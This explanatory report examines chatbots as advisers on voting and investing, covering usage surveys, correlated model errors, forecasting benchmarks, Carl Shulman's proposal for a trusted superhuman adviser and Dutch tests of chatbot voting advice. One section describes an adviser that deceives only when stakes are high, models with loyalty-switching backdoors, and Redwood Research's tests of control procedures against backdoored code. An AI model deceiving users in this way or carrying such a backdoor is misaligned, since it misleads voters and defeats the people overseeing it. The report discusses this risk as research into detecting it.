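# AI advisers to voters and investors: the risks of delegating political and financial judgement

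## Taking advice from software on votes and savings

People have begun to ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions they once asked a newspaper, a relative or a bank, such as which candidate shares their views, what a ballot measure would change and where to keep their savings. A chatbot in this role is an AI adviser, an AI system that informs or recommends while the person still decides. An AI delegate casts a vote, states a position or trades on the person's behalf. Voters in public elections have to mark their own ballots, so a chatbot can only advise them. Savers, by contrast, can hand a whole portfolio to a program, and some fund managers already use AI to prepare the votes they cast at company meetings with other people's shares.

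Chatbot advice on voting or saving is hard to judge by its results. Someone who follows a chatbot's bread recipe finds out the same day whether it was any good, but a voter may never learn whether another party would have served them better. A saver waits years and even then can hardly tell a good choice from a lucky one. Mistakes in widely used advice also affect people who never asked for it, because votes together decide who governs and trades together set prices.

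### Why people hand over the judgement

The standard explanation is rational ignorance, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). People don't study a subject when the effort would outweigh the benefit they could expect. Suppose the better of two candidates would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which candidate is better then has an expected value to that voter of a tenth of a cent. A public-spirited voter might also count the benefit to others. If the better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of a million citizens, the expected gain to all of them together is $1,000, which seems worth an evening's reading. But that is an argument from duty, and it doesn't change the voter's private incentive.

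Savings are a less clear case. A saver with $5,000 who finds a fund that returns one percentage point more gains $50 in the first year, so ten hours of reading earn $5 an hour. Unlike the voter, the saver keeps the whole gain, and it compounds. Over thirty years, $5,000 grows to about $21,600 at 5% and about $28,700 at 6%. Savers hold back because nobody can promise them that the reading will find the extra point.

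So people take shortcuts. They go by a party label, a union's endorsement or the opinion of a friend who works in a bank. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, places chatbots in this line and argues that the shortcut people reach for is now often the model's answer. Zu examined 4.3 million conversations with AI systems from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, most of it practical: users wanted information, a draft or help with a document far more often than they wanted to air an opinion. (The collections are not a sample of voters, so the 3.9% describes those users only.)

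A chatbot removes almost all the effort of getting an answer, but much less of the effort of checking one. Voters who had no reason to spend an evening reading about the candidates have no better reason to spend it checking a chatbot's advice, so the quality of that advice matters more for such voters than for people who read up on the subject anyway.

### Three older intermediaries

Voting advice applications (VAAs) are questionnaires that match a voter's answers to party positions by a published rule. The Dutch StemWijzer began on paper in 1989 and moved online in the late 1990s; Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has run the Wahl-O-Mat since 2002. In the Wahl-O-Mat, parties state their own positions on a few dozen propositions, and the voter marks each one as agree, neutral or disagree. A party gets two points for an identical answer, one for an answer one step away and none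 for an opposite answer. The voter can give chosen propositions double weight, and anyone can recompute the result by hand. The people who run a VAA influence the result mostly through their choice of propositions, since a party looks better or worse depending on what the questionnaire leaves out. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), an article from a consortium of Dutch universities, notes that many people turn to VAAs only days before an election. It recommends them over chatbots, which the Dutch data protection authority had just tested against VAAs and found unfit as voting aids.

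Robo-advisers are regulated services that use fixed rules to build and manage a portfolio based on a client's answers to questions. The client gives their age, their income, the date when they will need the money and roughly how large a loss they could bear. The service turns these answers into a risk score, uses the score to choose a mix of share and bond funds, then buys the funds and trades periodically to restore the mix. Two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. In the United States these firms owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. Only a minority of investors use robo-advisers. YouGov found in June 2026 that 9% of American investors without a current financial adviser had money in a robo-adviser account, although 40% thought such an account would do better than one they ran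 themselves.

Proxy advisers are firms that tell fund managers how to vote the shares they hold for clients. Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and mergers, and a large manager with stakes in thousands of companies votes on tens of thousands of such questions a year, most of them within a few weeks in spring. Rational ignorance applies to professionals too, because a manager who holds a tiny share of a company, and who splits any benefit of a better vote with every other shareholder, gains little by studying its pay plan. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. They publish recommendations under written policies, and some fund managers let them fill in the ballots automatically. The savers whose money bought the shares usually know nothing about the vote.

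A general-purpose chatbot can do a little of all three jobs without a published matching rule or a financial licence. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), does not regulate such chatbots, though it would probably regulate a tool made specifically to give financial advice. In the survey reported in the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% of respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation if the advice went wrong.

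### From explaining to acting

People usually start by delegating small tasks. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* follows several Americans as they work through their ballots for the 2026 midterms. Some of their requests are closer to asking for an explanation, and others are closer to asking for a decision.

The lightest use of a chatbot is to explain what a county commission does, what a ballot measure would change or what a fund charges. The user can check the answer against the text of the measure or the fund's own documents, which makes false statements fairly easy to catch but omissions much harder. Comparison involves more selection. Lisa Veldran, a retired city council staffer in Wisconsin, had Gemini draw up a table of two candidates for governor. She could verify any cell, but the choice of rows already favours one candidate or the other, and checking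 the cells would not reveal that. Lakshmi Iyer, who built a ballot guide for Pennsylvania with Claude, dealt with part of this problem by telling it to pick statements from the candidates' own speeches or official websites, so that readers can trace each entry.

A recommendation depends on how much weight each fact is given, as well as on the facts themselves. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by criteria of his choosing. Johnson can check whether a conclusion follows from his criteria, and he can change them and ask again. But nobody outside OpenAI can recompute the answer as they could a Wahl-O-Mat score. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University whom NPR interviewed,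 points out that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. He advises users to hide their own preferences when they ask.

When software acts on a person's behalf, the person can check it only before and after it acts. Beforehand they can set limits, such as a maximum sum or a list of forbidden investments. Afterwards they can read the record, which shows what the program bought but not what it passed over. A saver can sell a bad purchase at some cost, but a voter can't take back a vote once it has been cast.

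The difference between AI that recommends and AI that acts is smaller in practice than in theory. Of the FCA's respondents, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision solely on the output of AI. Someone who always does this has effectively delegated their investment decisions to AI, even if they still place the trades themselves.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. In October, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reported that only 8% of adults used them for information about that year's elections. Two in five of those people, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

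Surveys that ask about use more broadly report higher figures. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* found that 47% of adults used such tools at least occasionally to inform themselves about politics. Six months later, the same firm's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that most people disliked the idea of a chatbot helping them choose a candidate. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% of Americans get information about government from a chatbot at least daily, up from 6% in 2024, while only 7% put much trust in what they get.

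These counts miss people who read AI text without looking for it. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters in which 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but 62% expected to use Google Search, which often shows an AI summary above its results.

The figures for investors vary far more. The table lists those from the FCA, YouGov and *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025), a survey by the trading platform eToro, alongside the political polls. Quotation marks show a question's exact wording; the other entries are paraphrases.

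| Survey | Date | Country | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Sept 2025 | US | 1,000 adults | "How often do you use large language models … to inform yourself about politics?" | 53% never |
| Verasight | March 2026 | US | 1,000 adults | Comfort with a chatbot's help in choosing a midterm candidate | 63% not comfortable |
| Pew Research Center | Oct 2026 | US | 5,273 adults | Use of chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
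| AlgoSoc | Before the Oct 2025 election | Netherlands | 1,220 citizens | Likelihood of asking an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or issues | 10% likely, 13% maybe |
| FCA | July 2026 | UK | 666 people aged 18–40 who invest or would consider it | Use of AI for help with investing | 4 in 5 |
| YouGov | June 2026 | US | 854 investors with no current adviser | Use of AI to learn about investment products or strategies | 14% |
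| eToro | Aug 2025 | 13 countries | 11,000 retail investors | Use of AI tools to pick or alter investments | 19% |

AlgoSoc converts its Dutch figure of one in ten into 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole population, including children. The respondents also stated only a likelihood, not something they had done.

The figures for investors vary partly because the surveys define investors differently. The FCA's respondents were all 40 or younger, and some did not yet own any investments. Youth explains only a little of the gap, however. Among the youngest adults in YouGov's sample, the share was 25%, still less than a third of the FCA's figure.

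The activity being measured matters more. "Help with investing" covers somebody who once asked what a bond is, while eToro asked about changes to an actual portfolio. Two pairs of surveys show the size of the effect, because the same company collected the answers in each pair. The pollster Opinium produced eToro's 19% in August 2025. A year later it produced the 63% in Vested's *Investors Are Acting on Finfluencers and AI Faster Than They Trust Them*, which is the share of British and American investors who said they had used AI for any financial task in the past year. The FCA ran its survey on the Attest platform. TechRadar's *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems* reports that Attest's own poll of 2,000 British adults found 11% of under-45s seeking financial advice from chatbots.

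Sponsors also have interests. Boston 25 News' *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) reports the claim that three in four investors take investing questions to AI, which comes from SoFi, a company that sells investment accounts. Exame's *IA supera TikTok na busca por informações sobre investimentos, diz pesquisa* (2026) covers a survey by Brazil's capital markets association, which found that only 9% of investors there used AI assistants for information. But the highest figure comes from the FCA, which has nothing to sell, so commercial interest cannot be the only reason the figures differ. About a fifth is the most defensible estimate of the share of investors who let AI shape what they hold. eToro's figure is 19%, and International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports a finding by the fund manager Fidelity International that 23% of British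 retail investors use generative AI to support investment decisions.

### When many people ask the same source

An election can still pick the better candidate when most voters are rationally ignorant. Suppose a million people vote, of whom 980,000 toss a coin and 20,000 know which candidate is better. The coin-tossers split evenly, give or take about 500 votes, so the informed 20,000 decide the result. The Marquis de Condorcet proved more generally in 1785 that if every voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, because individual mistakes cancel out.

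If 20,000 of the coin-tossers ask one chatbot and get the same wrong answer, their votes exactly cancel the informed votes, and the election becomes a toss-up. Those 20,000 are 2% of the electorate, a smaller share than the 3% of American adults in Pew's survey who wanted voting suggestions (though those people used several chatbots, voted in different contests and presumably did not all follow the suggestions). Markets have no majority vote, but when many investors act on the same mistaken tip, they move the price, and those who buy last lose the most.

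A correlated error is a mistake that many people make together because they rely on the same source. Statisticians have a measure of what it costs. If each of N judgements has variance v, and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. An average of n independent judgements has variance v/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets the two equal and solves for n, which gives the effective number of independent judgements:

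N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ at zero, a million people count as a million. With ρ at 0.2, they count as 1,000,000 / 200,000.8, or about five. Adding more people does not help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, as *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out for majority votes among AI agents. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits it to a hundred. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the matching result for yes-or-no questions. If a million voters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the share who are right on any one question stays within a small fraction of a percentage point of 60%. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of that share is 22 percentage points, and wrong majorities are common.

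How well the majority judges depends on how voters come to share their errors, which the formula leaves out. *The Phases of Hierarchy* warns of this with a case in which all the voters copy a single answer one time in five and otherwise judge for themselves. The correlation is 0.2, yet with voters who are 60% accurate the majority is right 92% of the time. Suppose instead that each voter has a 45% chance of following one adviser, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judges alone. The correlation is again 0.2, but whenever the adviser is wrong, only a third of the voters are right, so the majority is right exactly as often as the adviser, 60% of the time. Five independent judges would be right 68% of the time. The second case, in which voters' mistakes no longer cancel out, looks far more like an electorate with a popular chatbot.

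Consulting several chatbots would help if their errors were independent, but studies have found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine AI systems that graded answers, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent graders. Ten such graders in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.5. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although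 at least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Tyler Black, a Nashville voter in NPR's report, checks what one chatbot tells him about local candidates against another, which will catch some inventions but not the errors both models share.

All these correlations were measured on AI systems answering test questions. The correlation among voters who consult them could be lower, since people ask different things and ignore some of the answers. Voters also shared errors before chatbots, because they watched the same channels and repeated the same party lines, so an adviser that corrects a common misunderstanding reduces correlated error. Carl Shulman's case for giving everyone a superhuman adviser, one whose judgement on a subject is more accurate than that of the best human experts, draws on that hope. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the majority in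 the example above is right just as often, which is much better than any voter alone. On the other 10% of questions, two voters in three are wrong together and outvote the third.

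## Carl Shulman's case for a superhuman adviser for everyone

Shulman, who studies how superhuman AI might change society, made his case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He expects AI to change mental work the most, and journalists, officials, politicians and voters all do mental work. He has little doubt that AI systems will eventually forecast events and weigh evidence better than any human. He is less sure that people will be able to tell honest from dishonest advice, or that good advice will arrive in time for the early decisions about AI.

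### What better advice would change

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. Even a 1% annual chance of such a loss would justify spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent it. Ignorance of the risk was part of the problem, but so were the incentives of officials and politicians. Officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the outbreak because a panic could have hurt their careers. Politicians who bought a vaccine before its trials had finished risked embarrassment if it failed, whereas few people would blame them for ordering too little.

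An adviser that everyone trusted would change those incentives. Officials who followed its advice could cite it if things went wrong, and those who ignored it would be easier to blame because voters could see what it had recommended. So Shulman expects benefits even if most people never consult it. He suggests that if 5% of voters asked it which party would leave them better off in four years, by their own standards, and voted accordingly, the political effect could be enormous. The effect would be just as large if the adviser's answer were wrong.

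Shulman expects the largest gains on questions that evidence does not quite settle. Suppose the most reasonable view is that a policy has a 70% chance of working, but its supporters act as though it were certain to work and its opponents as though it were certain to fail. If the adviser estimates 70%, and events it gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, both sides have a number they can use to plan.

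Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that politics is a contest for power, and that an opposition party might ask its own advisers how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman answered that such sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong people, a mistake good advisers would help them avoid. Advisers can help in this way only if voters want to know the truth, and Shulman conceded that people often prefer news that favours their side, and that some may choose an AI system that shields their beliefs from challenge. Cheap AI labour would also make propaganda for fringe views more polished. He thinks AI will leave public understanding either much better or much worse than today, and his best guess is much better.

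### Checking an adviser who knows more than you

Voters who need an expert usually can't check the expert's reasoning. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that laypeople still have indirect evidence. They can see whether an eclipse comes on the day an astronomer predicted, even if they can't follow her calculations. They can also ask whether other experts agree with her and whether she has something to gain. Shulman's proposals draw on the same kinds of evidence, but AI also allows some tests that nobody could run on a human.

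A model trained only on text from before 2022 does not know what happened in 2022. Developers can ask it to forecast that year's events, score the forecasts immediately and adjust the model towards the reasoning that worked, whereas human forecasters cannot forget a year and try again. The method has little data for the largest questions, because there is only one history to learn from. A model trained on the 2008 recession, for example, has clues about unemployment in 2009, so forecasting that unemployment is no longer a fair test. The working lives of a million people come much closer to a million independent examples. Shulman would therefore use rare large events mainly to check a model that had learned to reason on other material.

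A good track record might convince specialists, but most voters cannot verify that a company reported it honestly. Shulman therefore proposes that computer scientists on the left and on the right each train a model to predict accurately. They would then use interpretability techniques, which are methods for examining the inside of a neural network, to find out what the model represents as true. If the two models gave the same answer, a voter who understood none of the engineering could still see that political opponents had arrived at it separately. Shulman compares this to geology, where scientists of every religion agree roughly when the dinosaurs lived.

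Shulman also wants each faction to have auditors it trusts. He thought conservatives might accept an unwelcome fact from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok that they would dismiss if it came from ChatGPT, because Musk had more credibility with Republicans at the time than other technology executives did. Independent watchdogs could test all the companies' models for bias.

All of this requires access to the models. Shulman thinks the hardest period will be early on, when one company or country is well ahead and does not want to hand over the model that gives it its advantage.

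### Hall's three tasks

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, shares Shulman's hope but asks for more than accuracy. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay for his newsletter Free Systems, he compares AI to the printing press and says it should inform citizens and governments, represent people faithfully, and operate under rules that stop its makers from dominating its users. Hall discloses that he earns consulting income from Meta, a16z crypto and Forum AI.

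Hall relies on James Snyder and David Strömberg's study of American newspapers, *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), for evidence on the value of informing voters. They compared congressional districts that closely match a newspaper's sales area with districts that don't. A newspaper has more reason to write about a representative when most of its readers live in that representative's district. Where the match was close, representatives got more coverage, were better known to voters, and worked harder for their districts. Nobody draws districts to suit newspapers, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the coverage caused these differences.

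The newspaper example supports Shulman's public adviser better than it supports private chats. A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, and the representative knows that voters have read it. A chatbot could teach each voter just as much in private without making the representative feel watched.

Hall imagines AI delegates that represent citizens by following school board meetings, claiming benefits and suggesting how to vote. His experiments give reasons for caution. When he and his colleagues gave agents repetitive, grinding work, the agents more often adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. Small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals could also reverse an AI system's voting recommendations. Another risk is that the company that owns the model can alter a delegate at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told a delegate to file a complaint against that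 company. Shulman raises the same doubt about asking ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI.

Hall considers governing AI the hardest task. AI companies have published principles for their models, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can change them at any time. He wants outside bodies with real power over the companies but admits that the companies have little incentive to accept them. AI agents won't necessarily work out good rules for themselves either. When Hall asked a group of them to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done.

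### How far AI forecasting has come

Hall proposes geopolitical forecasting as a hard test of political reasoning, and it is the part of Shulman's plan with the most results so far. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. On Metaculus, people and programs forecast events such as the price of oil, and the cup rewards those whose forecasts are closest to the truth for longest. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

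Anyone can enter the cup, so the humans in it are not necessarily the best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which ten of its top human forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as a team of the best bots. Metaculus (2026) reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in the spring round. The table gives the bot team's scores from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

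| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best bots have nearly caught up with the Pros but have not overtaken them. In the summer's individual rankings, four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot.

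ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

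The institute had last collected forecasts from its superforecasters in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticises the comparison for this and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but it also raises a problem that applies whoever won. ForecastBench gives entrants the current prediction-market price for some questions, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was given. That includes the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't show that humans are better. But a program could score well on these questions largely by repeating the market price.

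AI forecasters are far cheaper and faster than human ones, even if their accuracy is not superhuman. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Most voters and savers could never afford the human version, so an AI adviser that only equalled it would still be a large improvement for them. However, Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest buyers and that small investors may soon be unable to profit on prediction markets.

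### What a forecasting record leaves out

Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead, but voters care about what a government will do over four years and sometimes over forty. Voters also need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow if a party won, because knowing that a party has a 60% chance of winning does not help anyone decide whether it deserves to win. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In the blog's *Open Thread 461*, he passes on a reply from Cassi, the company whose system led ForecastBench in July, saying that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. A company's confidence in its own product is weak evidence, but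 the institute is preparing a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a weak economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then stays weak after they win. A forecaster would correctly predict a worse economy if the Democrats win, even though their victory wouldn't cause it. The institute's researchers are studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which, unlike in a real election, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

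To check advice about distant effects, Shulman proposes testing an adviser's methods on the past. Researchers could give a model only what people knew in 1900 and see whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. If the same rules of reasoning work on many old questions with known answers, people have some reason to trust them on open ones. This is reasonable, but history offers few independent cases of this size, and a method that would have anticipated a discovery in physics may be no use for judging pension reform.

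Conflicts of values are a harder limit on what an adviser can do, and Hall accepts that no amount of intelligence will undo some of them. Shulman replies that many apparent disputes over values rest on factual claims. For example, opponents of women's entry into the professions argued that women did not want such work. He notes that the ban would have been pointless if that were true. An adviser that exposed claims like this would narrow many disagreements but not end them, because two voters can accept the same forecast that a tax rise will shorten hospital waits by three weeks and still disagree about whether three weeks are worth the money. The adviser has to get that judgement from the voter and apply it faithfully.

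### When agreement proves little

Shulman's voter trusts the answer because rival systems agree on it. How strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on why they agree. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If one copies the other, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. A voter who sees only that they agree can't tell which case applies.

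Current models share many of their errors, and forecasting bots can also read the same market prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions no better than the market did. According to the system's own explanation, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Several such systems could agree with one another without adding any information beyond what market prices already reflect.

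Shulman answers that the rivals want different things. Left-wing and right-wing developers are unlikely to build the same slant into their models on purpose, so agreement between the models is good evidence against deliberate bias but much weaker evidence against an error that both sides hold in good faith. Alexander gives a likely example. In early summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and he counts this among a run of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Opposed sponsors would not have caught that mistake, which only events exposed. A model's record on questions whose outcomes surprised nearly everyone should therefore count for more than agreement between models on questions where the usual view turned out to be right.

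### An adviser that behaves well until it matters

A dishonest adviser could give accurate answers for years and deceive people only when a lot depended on the answer. If auditors check 3,000 answers picked at random and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is deceptive. But that result applies only to the kind of answers they sampled. An adviser that deceives only in the last week of a close election would pass. So would a model with a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when it receives a particular code word. Shulman warns that a contractor could sell the American military a system that switches its loyalty in this way.

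His reply is to design tests that would catch a lying model. Researchers would train a model to deceive them, rewarding it whenever a falsehood got through, and then tighten the rules of evidence until only true claims could pass. Science already has similar rules. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and Shulman says the findings of these studies replicate far more often than those in many other journals, where roughly half do. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried something similar with software. They had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested procedures for getting useful code from it without letting a backdoor through. The procedures helped but were not perfect.

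A weaker model that people trust could also cross-examine a stronger one that they don't, because following an argument is easier than finding it. This suits questions where the evidence can be laid out step by step, but it helps less when a forecast rests on overall judgement, because an adviser can give plausible reasons that didn't produce the forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasons, beside those of human experts. Readers can examine the reasons and later check the outcomes, but they can't tell whether the reasons given were the real ones. Shulman said in 2024 that it was very hard to be sure that another company's or country's model had no hidden loyalties, and he urged governments to fund research on the problem.

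### What happens to people who rely on it

If the tests succeed and the adviser is both honest and better than any expert, voters would have even less reason to study politics than they have now, since an evening's reading would rarely improve on the adviser's answer. Skills fade without practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. The doctors found growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the change, and in 22% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, and spotting a growth on a screen is not much like judging a manifesto, but the doctors were experienced specialists and the drop came within months.

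If voters lost their skill in the same way, fewer people would notice the adviser's remaining mistakes. Shulman expects AI to make it practical for a watchdog to check a billion claims. That would help, as long as some people can still judge the watchdog's AI.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a larger loss that could happen without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions lose practical reasons to respond to citizens, even if every citizen keeps the vote. Shulman's own example is military coups. Democracies have depended in part on soldiers who would refuse to overthrow an elected government, and automated forces remove that protection unless someone designs them to refuse as well.

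An adviser does not cause this loss of influence by itself, and could help counter it. A citizen whose AI follows every council vote is harder to ignore than one who never hears of the meeting. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to strengthen human influence, as well as for regulation and international coordination. But knowing what a government is doing won't help citizens much if the government no longer needs anything from them. How soon that could happen depends on how fast AI replaces human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence.

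## Chatbots tested against voting guides in the Netherlands and Germany

Testers can't check a voting recommendation against later events, as they can a forecast, so they compare chatbots with voting advice applications (VAAs). A Dutch regulator compared chatbots with two VAAs and told voters to stay away from chatbots. Two researchers in Rome used a formula that works much like a VAA and found that just over half of German voters would have chosen a party closer to their views by following a chatbot.

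### The Dutch test

The Dutch data protection authority, which also supervises AI, published its test on 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election. The test compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and another Dutch guide, Kieskompas. *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in the Dutch parliament and asked for voting advice. Since every profile belonged to a party, the testers knew roughly which party a good adviser would recommend.

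Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the press statement on the test, reports that in more than 56% of cases the chatbots put first either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, which the statement does not name, the share was above 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the overall share into 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats, the Calvinist SGP and DENK, which draws many voters from migrant families, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

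The chatbots recommended the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA far too often for it to be chance. Parliament had 15 parties, so the typical voters of these two made up two fifteenths of the profiles, or 13%. Even if the chatbots matched all of those voters to the right party, about 43% of their recommendations sent another party's typical voter to one of the two. For the chatbot that recommended the two parties more than 80% of the time, the minimum is two thirds.

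The authority complained of a "highly distorted and polarised view" of politics, as quoted in Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). "Distorted" is fair, but "polarised" fits less well, because GroenLinks-PvdA is a mainstream party with rivals further to its left. The chatbots seem to have picked the biggest party on each side, as polls at the time gave these two the most seats. D66, which the chatbots seldom named, narrowly won the election. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Euronews that language models tend to pick what looks like a safe choice for the voter's side and can fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with much less media coverage, surprisingly often, which doesn't fit his explanation.

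The chatbots' favourite party changed when the question was vaguer. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a Dutch test in which they had no voter profile and chose based only on what would be good for the Netherlands. ChatGPT named D66 in three-quarters of cases, Grok usually named the VVD, Gemini changed its advice and Copilot declined to give any. So a chatbot's choice without a voter profile is a poor guide to what it will recommend when given one.

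The authority's figures do not measure how often chatbots would give real voters the wrong advice. Real voters are not spread evenly over 15 parties. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won just under 30% of the vote, so more of the recommendations would have been right in practice. Few people also give a chatbot a full list of their positions. Finally, a count of first choices gives all mistakes equal weight, although a typical supporter of the Party for the Animals loses much less by switching to GroenLinks-PvdA than to the PVV.

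Before the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority ran a second test, adding Claude as a fifth chatbot. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*, only 1% of the chatbots' first choices were local parties, which had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. The two shares should match only if the test voters resembled the electorate, but it seems unlikely that any fair mix of voters would bring the share down to 1%. The authority blames training data that contain little about local parties. It may well be right, since the chatbots could hardly name any, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*. The chatbots withheld advice in only 7% of requests.

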